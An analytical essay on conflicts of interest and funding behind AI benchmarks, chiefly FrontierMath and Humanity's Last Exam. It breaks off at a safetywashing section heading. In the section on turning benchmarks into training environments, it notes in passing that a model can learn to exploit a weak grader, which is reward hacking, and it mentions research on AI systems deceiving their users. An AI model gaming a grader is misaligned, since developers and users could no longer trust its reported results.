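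| Test of Google's AI co-mathematician | Google DeepMind | Epoch ran the test | Google: all 48 private Tier 4 problems | The engagement, in the list of clients |

Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, most of which mathematicians wrote or improved at a symposium where a panel of experts approved them. Epoch AI disclosed in its January 2025 clarification that OpenAI had commissioned harder problems, so people who joined the project later could know about the sponsor beforehand. The holdout was also better than in the original collection, where OpenAI had the questions for the held-out problems and lacked only the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch kept both the questions and the answers for 20 of the 48 private problems, so OpenAI could not hire mathematicians to solve those 20.

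This protection is limited in practice because when Epoch tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers. Epoch ran some of the Tier 4 tests by typing the problems into the companies' web apps. A determined developer could collect the held-out questions, though it would still have to work out the answers.

Epoch's promise to keep ownership applied to benchmarks after Tier 4. Epoch has publicly described who can see the Tier 4 problems, but not who owns them. OpenAI probably does, because it commissioned them as an extension of a benchmark it already owned.

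The early results showed no sign of leaked answers. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it did not (55%). A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The gap is in the same direction as GPT-5.2 Pro's, but the two results are not independent evidence because the models solve many of the same problems.

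In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, it released a corrected version, v2, which fixed 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the errors in all 19 affected the expected answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

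OpenAI paid for the 2026 audit of the data. A developer has more interest in removing errors that lower its model's score than in finding errors that raise it. Reviewers who looked only at problems where an OpenAI model disagreed with the answer key would tend to find errors that lowered its score, but there is no sign that Epoch worked this way. The final share of faulty problems, 42%, was higher than the share the AI review had flagged, so the human reviewers seem to have done more than approve the AI's flags. Correct answers also help every developer's model. Epoch could settle the matter by publishing which models took part in the review, how it chose the problems to recheck, and how many flags the human reviewers rejected.

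GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). That score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98% and calls the test saturated. Astra later solved the remaining problem, which no AI had solved before, and Epoch agreed that the tier was saturated.

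Separate scores for the held-out and accessible problems would add little. Even if all seven deleted problems came from the held-out set, Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13, whose solutions only Epoch had. If Epoch kept those solutions to itself during the audit, leaked answers cannot explain the result. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for o3's score in December 2024.

The jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Astra's 97.6% exaggerates the improvement, though, because the first score comes from the uncorrected test.

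### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Because the problems have no known answers, the question of who holds them doesn't arise. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. This works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For instance, a model might have to find whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the verifier only has to substitute them and check whether both sides are equal.

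*FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot, names Schmidt Sciences as the funder in its first line. *About FrontierMath*, published for the full launch in July 2026, states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and that anyone may buy access to the verifiers. Epoch also disclosed that OpenAI was the only buyer up to then. So Epoch kept all three promises. Although the offer is open to everyone, OpenAI again has something other developers lack, this time because they haven't bought it.

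That advantage matters less than it did for FrontierMath, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not yet exist. If a solution is correct, the model has solved an open problem, even if it took a thousand attempts. But when those attempts are private, outsiders can't necessarily tell how rarely the model succeeds or how much it costs. Epoch does not report a percentage score for this benchmark. It removes each problem once someone has solved it, and estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution that anyone could find and verify.

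*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) deals with the missing information about cost. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies have announced solutions to some of them. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that nobody compares different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model could have solved them first. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, picked 68 he considered significant and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch had AI translate the others.

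Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the benchmark's 68 problems, while two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The computing for all attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official runs.

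No other model got those extra attempts, so a table that counted them would have favoured OpenAI. Epoch kept them out of the score and said so twice. But it did not name a sponsor for the benchmark in the announcement, or explain who paid for the extra computing on OpenAI's unreleased model. Epoch may have used its own funds, since Coefficient Giving had granted it $600,000 in July for computing, or OpenAI may have supplied the computing free. Epoch could have clarified this in one sentence, and free computing would be a benefit in kind that belongs in the announcement.

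The problems are public, so the benchmark has no holdout. When comparing models, Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ended. It needed that plan almost immediately. Epoch notes that OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October 2026 solved many of the problems. A developer that publishes proofs can therefore reduce the number of problems available for comparing later models.

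### When the tested company is the client

A later commission, to evaluate Google's AI co-mathematician, an assistant for research mathematicians, avoided most of the problems of the 2024 contract. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into the system themselves and collected the answers. Google's developers did not see the problems and could not watch the system while it worked. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time, including three that no system had solved before, but it failed on two that others had solved.

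Google paid for a measurement and received only a score. But fees for this kind of service might not have covered the cost of writing several hundred problems, and a competitor had paid for the test that produced Google's score.

Epoch had sold evaluations before. xAI commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, and Google commissioned *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Both open with a notice that Epoch kept editorial control. The Deep Think report found that Google's model had set a record. The Grok report praised the model's long calculations but found that it relied on them and on background knowledge. Epoch later compared the strongest versions of three companies' models on Tier 4 and announced that Grok 4 Heavy lagged behind, even though xAI had been a client.

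Epoch's editorial control over a paid report cannot correct for the company's choice of which model to evaluate. A company is more likely to commission a detailed study of a model it is proud of, so paid reports will tend to cover strong models, even if they are accurate. Epoch's public dashboard is the better source for comparisons because Epoch decides which models to test.

Google DeepMind also had a part in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one figure for each model. It commissioned and co-wrote a paper, called "Rosetta Stone", on how to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch developed the index from this method and says it launched the index independently. The choice of benchmarks could still introduce bias, because adding several that suit one company would raise its models' scores. The rankings don't obviously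 favour Google. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's Astra first in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. That doesn't prove the index is neutral, since Google's models might deserve a lower place than they have.

### Safety donors and a neutral organisation

Epoch puts public understanding first and remains neutral on whether AI progress is good. It does not claim to be working for AI safety, and it does not lobby or recommend policies.

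For paid work, Epoch therefore prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, wants the results to be public, and asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that charitable donations don't subsidise Google and OpenAI. This is sensible, but higher fees also give Epoch more to lose if a client leaves. *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI's brochure for these services, includes FrontierMath as an example of what a client can commission.

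Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more money in a future where AI grows quickly and its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it is also the kind of equity conflict that medical guidelines treat as a serious risk, and Epoch discloses neither the size of the holdings nor the names of the companies. The conflict is more relevant to Epoch's forecasts of how much computing power AI will need than to its mathematics test scores, which will hardly move a chip maker's share price. Investors do read the forecasts, and Epoch's clients include the venture capital firm Sequoia and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Epoch could publish its holdings, or limit them to broad index funds, with very little sacrifice.

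Despite this neutrality, most of Epoch's money comes from donors concerned about AI risk. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, partly by holding a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on the problems. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, although OpenAI owned the benchmark and Epoch, which ran it, did not regard it as safety work.

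That can still be a reasonable use of the money. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare for dangerous AI needs to know how fast AI is improving, and people on all sides are more likely to believe an organisation that isn't campaigning. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's grants on AI governance, says his team often uses Epoch's reports to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says the company uses the Rosetta Stone method to understand its unreleased models and is exploring whether the method can help forecast dangerous capabilities.

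The same information helps people who want to build AI faster. Epoch's research on what might hold back the growth of AI training is useful to regulators, but also to companies trying to remove those obstacles. It seems most accurate to call Epoch's work research that safety donors find useful. Calling it safety work would imply an aim that Epoch disclaims, and would make it too easy to accuse Epoch of hypocrisy whenever a project helps a developer. The donors have the harder question to answer, because they do have a safety aim and must judge whether the benefit to regulators and researchers outweighs the help to developers.

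### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, Epoch researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced a new company, Mechanize. Sevilla wrote that three other employees left with Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, and described the company's purpose as creating the data needed for AI to automate work tasks.

TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) reports that the founders described a more ambitious goal, automating all work, starting with office jobs, and that they measured their potential market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Their investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; and Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot of FrontierMath.

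Mechanize builds training environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader whose score serves as the reward when a developer trains a model. It began with software engineering tasks. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the company was already working with Anthropic.

Some people in AI safety were dismayed by the launch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said it more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into work on AI capabilities. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds research into it, said he respected the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be a great loss for most people.

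Of these objections, only Habryka's concerns Epoch, and the launch does not prove it. OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, so Besiroglu had no right to sell them, and most of Epoch's other research was already public. The founders could still take with them the skill and reputation they had acquired, partly with money from donors worried about AI. But Epoch has also trained people for safety work. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users and developers.

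Sevilla wrote that starting companies was not Epoch's purpose, but it was natural for staff to move on. He added that if former employees wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, it might negotiate a fair price with them. That would compensate Epoch, but it does little for a donor who would never have paid for the work had they known a company would use it to speed up automation.

Besiroglu replied to the critics that complete automation would produce enormous wealth, and that people whose wages fell could live on investments, rents and government payments. This answers Aguirre only if the wealth reaches people who own nothing to invest or rent out, which depends on political decisions that Mechanize does not control. The founders later argued in *The future of AI is already written* that full automation will come whoever builds it, so people can choose only whether to hasten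 it. Even if that is true, the safety researchers objected largely to the haste. They wanted more time to make the technology safe, and a company that exists to bring automation sooner reduces that time.

Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, has kept funding it, with grants of more than $26 million in 2026 alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given twice. Either the donors did not hold Epoch responsible for Mechanize or they considered Epoch's research worth the risk.

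### How a benchmark becomes a training environment

The move from FrontierMath to Mechanize was technically a short one, because a benchmark with an automatic grader already has most of what reinforcement learning requires. Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which a model tries things and a reward tells it which attempts went well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits the recent progress in mathematics partly to the fact that answers there are right or wrong, so that models can learn from their mistakes. One common form of the method works as follows:

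1. The trainer gives the model a problem, such as a FrontierMath question that asks for a short program returning a number.
2. The model makes several independent attempts, say 16.
3. The grader compares each answer with the key and gives it 1 or 0. A benchmark run would end here, with someone writing down the score.
4. The trainer subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
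5. The training software adjusts the model so that the steps in attempts with a positive number become more likely, and the steps in the others less likely.
6. The trainer repeats this with thousands of other problems.

Only the last three steps are new, and none of them requires a human to read the model's work, so a company that sells training environments wants people who can write difficult tasks that a computer can grade.

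But a benchmark isn't always a good training environment. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the average is zero, every attempt gets zero, and the model learns nothing. It also learns nothing from a problem it always solves. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. If it solves the problem 25% of the time, the chance is 99%. So problems written to defeat every existing model are nearly useless for training at first, and become useful around when models begin to make progress on them.

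A few hundred problems are also too few for training, since a model trained on them repeatedly may memorise the answers, which would make the test worthless as a measurement. Developers therefore gain more from copying the benchmark's design than from training on its problems. Once a public test shows that a certain kind of task is valuable and can be graded, a developer can pay a supplier for thousands of similar tasks, and a holdout can't prevent this.

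Errors in the grader do more damage in training than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer key loses a model a point. In training, the wrong key rewards the wrong answer and makes the model more likely to give it again. A model can also learn to exploit a weak grader instead of doing the task. The proof checker in Epoch's Erdős benchmark resists deliberate cheating, so it would be as valuable for training as it is for measurement.

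Open Problems shows how close the two uses have become. A model cannot learn much from a problem it never solves, but Epoch tests its verifiers on variants with known solutions, and a developer could train on similar variants, starting with easy ones. Epoch's public description of the verifier sales mentions no ban on this. A developer does not need to buy a verifier to confirm a single solution, because Epoch offers to check solutions sent by email. Buying one lets the developer check any number of attempts privately and automatically. OpenAI may want to do that only to search for solutions, but training a model on the problems would require the same ability.

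## Humanity's Last Exam: a safety nonprofit and a data company

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers, covering more than a hundred subjects from ecology to Biblical Hebrew. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI models. No AI developer commissioned the exam, and most of its questions and answers are public, so nobody has the exclusive access that OpenAI had to FrontierMath. The makers may have conflicts of interest, however, because Scale's customers include developers whose models the exam ranks, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised both Scale and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

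### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an interview recorded shortly before the project began, Hendrycks explained that a small group of specialists will rarely write a large set of questions. He planned to ask a great many experts for one or two each. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature, describe how the organisers chose the questions:

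1. A contributor submitted a question with its answer and an explanation. The website immediately put the question to GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without an image also went to two smaller or earlier versions of o1.
2. The question went forward only if the models failed. A question with an exact answer had to defeat all of them, while one model could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
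3. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. The organisers and a group of expert reviewers approved the final set.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had 3,000 public questions when it came out that January. The organisers then offered rewards for finding errors and removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web. The final set has 2,500 questions.

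The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. The Nature paper credits both organisations with funding the work but doesn't specify how they divided the cost. Hendrycks seems to have told The Cognitive Revolution that Scale was paying, though the transcript is garbled at that point. Both names were on the paper from the first version, so the sponsorship was disclosed from the start, unlike FrontierMath's.

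The organisers also kept a private set of questions, which Hendrycks said would catch cheating and deter companies from "juicing their numbers". After the release, they drew a second private set from thousands of late submissions. Comparing public and private scores is a much more sensitive check on an exam this large than on FrontierMath, whose holdout could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 points. If the private set had 500 questions and a model scored about 25%, a gap of a little over four points would be statistically significant. But the Nature paper gives neither the size of the private set nor any model's score on it. The private set can deter developers only if they believe somebody will make the comparison and publish it.

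### What the filter did to the scores

The models' early scores were very low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers say this was partly by design, because they had discarded the questions these models could answer.

The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose each of six models would answer a question correctly one time in ten. The question passes the filter if all six fail on a single attempt, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. When the organisers test the models again, each will get about a tenth of such questions right without having improved. The Nature paper therefore warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

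The filter also makes some comparisons unfair. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, slightly more than o1 scored on the full exam. This doesn't show that R1 was as good as o1, because the organisers had removed the questions o1 could answer and kept those that only R1 could answer.

The organisers also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers, and found that models often reported high confidence in wrong ones. GPT-4o's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 89%. Confident errors matter for safety, but the filter exaggerates the tendency to make them. A model that gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets nine right is perfectly calibrated, but it looks badly overconfident if the filter keeps only the question it got wrong. The later models give better evidence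 because nobody chose the questions to defeat them in particular, and GPT-5 still had a calibration error of 50%.

GPT-5 also had the highest score in the Nature paper, 25.3%, with a margin of 1.7 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and newer models have almost certainly passed that score. The organisers post more recent results on the exam's website. Developers could download the public questions before GPT-5 was trained, so the missing private scores matter more for this result than for the first ones.

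The organisers say the early scores show a marked gap between AI and the frontier of human expertise. That is fair if "human expertise" means the combined expertise of a thousand specialists. One question asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks the reader to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Very few people could answer both, so a score of 25% on the exam may already be beyond any individual.

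### Hendrycks's capability tests and safety work

Before Humanity's Last Exam, Hendrycks led the work on the capability benchmarks MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects that became a standard test for language models, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He has also spent much of his career warning about AI, including while he worked on these benchmarks.

| Year | Work | What it is |
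|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GELU | A mathematical component of neural networks |
| 2021 | MMLU | Capability benchmark of academic knowledge |
| 2021 | MATH | Capability benchmark of competition mathematics |
| 2021 | APPS | Capability benchmark of programming |
| 2021 | Jiminy Cricket | Test of whether game-playing agents behave morally |
| 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | One-sentence public warning about extinction |
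| 2024 | WMDP | Test of knowledge useful for building weapons, with a method for removing it |
| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | Capability benchmark of expert knowledge |
| 2025 | MASK | Test of honesty |
| 2025 | Remote Labor Index | Capability benchmark of how much remote work AI can automate |

Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

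The most direct contribution to capabilities on this list is GELU, which isn't a benchmark. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he came up with it in the first week of an internship to show he could do ordinary research before turning to safety. By his account, nearly every leading language model now uses it or a close variant. He says he has concentrated on safety research ever since. That period includes his work on MMLU and MATH, so he evidently regards measuring capabilities as part of safety work, or at least compatible with it.

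He gave several reasons for this in the interview. One concerned a companion benchmark of abstract patterns, which he wanted to make harder than anything humans can solve. He argued that if the world ever decides to limit how fast AI improves, someone will have to measure that speed, which will require questions that are still difficult after AI has overtaken people. He said the exam itself would show how far this kind of test can go. A model that passed would have expert knowledge but would not necessarily be able to act on it over many steps. The Nature paper adds that scientists and policymakers need a common reference point when they discuss risks and regulation.

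These are good reasons for somebody to measure capabilities, but less convincing reasons for a safety organisation to do it, unless nobody else would do it equally well. MATH might be evidence either way. According to Scale AI, Hendrycks recalled that the best model scored below 10% on it in 2021, and that few people predicted the scores above 90% that followed three years later. The test gave anyone watching an early warning, but it also gave developers a clear number to improve.

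In the same interview, Hendrycks described a planned test of practical virology and said he wanted scores on it to stay low, because a model that did well could help someone make a biological weapon. The exam's organisers took a similar precaution by banning questions related to weapons of mass destruction. But he showed no such concern about developers trying to raise their scores on the rest of the exam, perhaps because he believes that progress depends much more on computing power and data than on research insight. He said that computing power alone had a correlation of roughly 95% with the benchmark performance of openly available models. If he is right, one more exam can't speed up progress much. But by the same reasoning, people who know how much computing power a model used already know roughly how capable it is, so they learn less from the exam than its makers suggest.

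The Center for AI Safety states on its *Research Projects* page that it does not pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. The exam doesn't break this rule, because asking a model questions does not make it more capable. The rule doesn't cover tests that help others improve their models.

The two partners presented the exam differently. Summer Yue, Scale's director of research, said it "provides a roadmap for future research and development" by identifying where models fall short. Scale describes itself in the same announcement as accelerating the progress of AI, while the Center describes its mission as reducing the risks. The same questions can serve both purposes, but a donor who supports the Center because of those risks might reasonably object to paying for a roadmap for AI development.

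### Advising for a dollar

Hendrycks has had ties to at least three AI companies, and in each case he gave up or declined nearly all the money.

He became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, the year Musk founded it. TIME reports that he took a $1 annual salary and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. He has said he turned down about $20 million in xAI shares. He told the magazine that competition between companies was the largest risk, but that he expected xAI to become a leading developer anyway and would rather be there to advise on safety.

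He had also become an adviser to Scale by November 2024, while the exam was being built. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his joke that the job paid $12 a year, twelve times as much as his job at xAI. He had no equity in either company.

The third company, Gray Swan, caused the most trouble. Hendrycks co-founded the company, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. It launched publicly in June 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the most powerful models. The Center's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, pointed out that developers would need auditing data to comply, and that Gray Swan seemed well placed to sell it. Five weeks later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks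 would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company denied that it had designed its products for the bill's audits or ever would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Hendrycks removed his most obvious conflict of interest by giving up his Gray Swan stake, because he could no longer profit if the law increased demand for the company's products. He did so only after public criticism, and the announcement did not say who received the shares or whether he was paid for them. He still had a reason to want the company to succeed, because he advised it and had helped create it. That is a much weaker interest than equity, and many academics have a similar one in companies their students founded. It also has little to do with the exam, which Gray Swan did not sell or sponsor.

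His token salaries at xAI and Scale likewise meant that he earned almost nothing from the companies. Someone who turns down $20 million is probably not skewing exam results for money. But an adviser can still have a professional interest in a company's success, and may value his influence there enough to avoid embarrassing it. He may also know things about unreleased models that he can't discuss. The main issue at Scale was that the Center had a large project that depended partly on the company's money, staff and computing, and would have depended on them just as much if he had refused the $12.

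It isn't clear whether Hendrycks still holds these roles. The latest dated evidence for the xAI post is SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), in which the Singapore government's conference on AI still listed him as the company's safety adviser in April 2025. For the Scale post, the latest is the November 2024 report.

The Center's relations with xAI have since changed. In June 2026 the Center appointed a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, as its president. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim sued xAI about a week after the announcement, alleging that it had fired him for objecting to its neglect of safety. The Center would be unlikely to choose him if it wanted to protect xAI.

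The Center has also campaigned against another company in the exam's rankings. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center had signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of recklessness. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, says that the Center led the statement, and argues that safety groups avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing its money. Criticising a company on principle isn't a conflict of interest. But if Hendrycks was still advising xAI at the time, the Center was campaigning against a competitor of a company its director advised, and readers of the statement should have been told. He could clear this up by publishing a list of his roles with their start and end dates.

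### A seller of data that ranks its customers

Scale would have a conflict of interest even without Hendrycks's advisory work, because it sells training data to AI developers and also publishes rankings of their models. Some of these rankings appear on its SEAL leaderboards, which use secret questions and expert judges.

Bansal and Maini argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that this combination is risky even when everyone is honest. They note that Scale named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. A company in that position has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients. It might also use similar questions in training data and tests, or employ the same people to write training answers and later judge models. Those people would tend to prefer models trained on their own work.

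They tested the last possibility with a simulation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new requests, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 407 times out of 803. Claude chose its own 489 times. Converted into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, the two copies were 7 points apart with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points apart with Claude.

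Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. But the percentages differ only because each divides the same 93-vote disagreement between the judges by a different total. The experiment shows that each judge favoured its own pupil more than the other judge did. It can't show which judge was biased, since Claude's pupil may have been somewhat better. Language models also tend to prefer their own writing, so human experts might judge differently.

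Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings, and argue only that it could happen. The paper includes no reply from Scale. Maini is also affiliated with DatologyAI, which curates training data, so he has some commercial interest in how people regard Scale. The paper's main proposal, which is modest and sensible, is that anyone who ranks models should publish their financial ties to the developers and separate the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests.

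Most of this applies only weakly to Humanity's Last Exam. Its questions have fixed answers, so an expert's taste in prose doesn't affect the score. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, checks each response against the answer key. This leaves a little room for favouritism, but the answers are usually a number, a letter or a short phrase. Anyone can download the public questions and repeat the test with a different checker.

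Scale had another interest in the exam, which Bansal and Maini do not discuss. It sells expert-written training data, and when every leading model fails an expert-level test, developers learn what they need to buy. This gives Scale a reason to make the exam hard and to publicise low scores, without favouring any particular customer.

In June 2025, Meta bought a large stake in Scale, which gave a company that trains its own models a financial interest in one that ranks them against competitors. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive and one of the exam's three senior authors, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale helped to collect and review the exam's private questions, so it presumably has copies. There is no evidence that Meta has seen or used them, but they are meant to catch developers who cheat, so a company partly owned by a developer is a poor choice to look after them.

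### The disputed answers

The exam's most serious known fault is that many of its answers may be wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for biology, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. These subjects make up about 18% of the exam, or some 450 questions, so a 30% error rate would mean about 135 wrong answers. One of the auditors, Jon Laurent, had led work on a separate biology benchmark, so he knew the problem well but also had a competing product.

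The organisers responded in the Nature paper with their own review, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. When they counted a question as faulty after a single objection, as they believe FutureHouse had, the figure rose to 25%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. The organisers had several reviewers discuss each question and let its author respond. They report that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

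That is a good argument for using several reviewers. Their other explanations are less reassuring. They say that some questions depend on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check in the published literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But the same paper describes every answer as unambiguous and easily verifiable, and an answer is neither if readers have to trust a contributor's unpublished experience. The organisers also made the final decisions about errors in their own exam, including those reported through a programme that offered rewards for finding them. Participants had to report errors privately and were disqualified if they posted one in public, although Scale promised to publish a list of the reported problems.

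The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 200 questions. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%, and GPT-5's 25% would amount to about 30% of the valid questions. That correction is small at GPT-5's level, but errors of this size would make it impossible to tell excellent models apart near the top of the scale. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach that point.

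The filter probably accounts for many of the errors. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempted questions came with a wrong answer, that would be 2,100 questions. A model that answered one of these correctly would not match the key, so the filter would record a failure and pass the question on. Nearly all 2,100 would get through and make up 16% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers. The real numbers will differ, because contributors often reworked a question and tried again. But any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong will collect mistakes this way unless someone checks every answer. The organisers acknowledge that they did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full.

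### Whether any flaw served a sponsor

Scale's interest in showing that models still needed expert data doesn't adequately explain the errors, even though they served that interest by lowering every model's score. Researchers with nothing to sell also filter out questions that models can answer, and this tends to leave bad answers in their benchmarks too. Scale and the Center also paid people to find the errors, ran two audits before release and published an unflattering estimate of how many remained. They could have done more, especially by hiring experts to solve every question, but that would have cost far more than the prizes.

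The organisers probably chose the models for the filter because they were the best known in autumn 2024. The filter included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but none from xAI, which could in theory have given Grok a slight advantage, since the filter worked against the models it included. But the main results table in the Nature paper leaves out both Grok and Meta's models, which suggests that the organisers weren't trying to promote either company.

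The failure to disclose is easier to establish. The Nature paper states that "The authors declare no competing interests." But they include employees of Scale, which sold data to companies whose models the paper ranks. They also include Hendrycks, whose posts at Scale and xAI had both been public since 2024. Nature received the paper in May 2025 and accepted it that November, so Meta's investment and Wang's move both took place during the review. These ties were conflicts of interest, and the authors should have declared them, even though the paper names Scale as a funder and an author and a well-informed reader could work out the rest. Iterate.ai's authors declared theirs in a paper about a much less prominent benchmark.

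None of this is a reason to reject the exam's public scores, which anyone can reproduce. But outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private set. The Center could take sole charge of the second private set, run the leading models on it without Scale, and publish each developer's results beside its public scores. It should start with Meta's models.

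## The safetywashing study: does a safety benchmark measure safety or general capability?

To apply its rule against research that makes models safer only by making them more capable, the Center for AI Safety needs a way to tell whether a safety gain comes only from greater capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at the Center, proposed one. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on capability benchmarks. On about half of the safety benchmarks, more capable models tended to do better, so a company could raise its safety score just by building a larger model. The researchers call presenting such a gain as progress in safety "safetywashing". Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper and made the main decisions about how to present it.

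### Capability as a side effect of safety research

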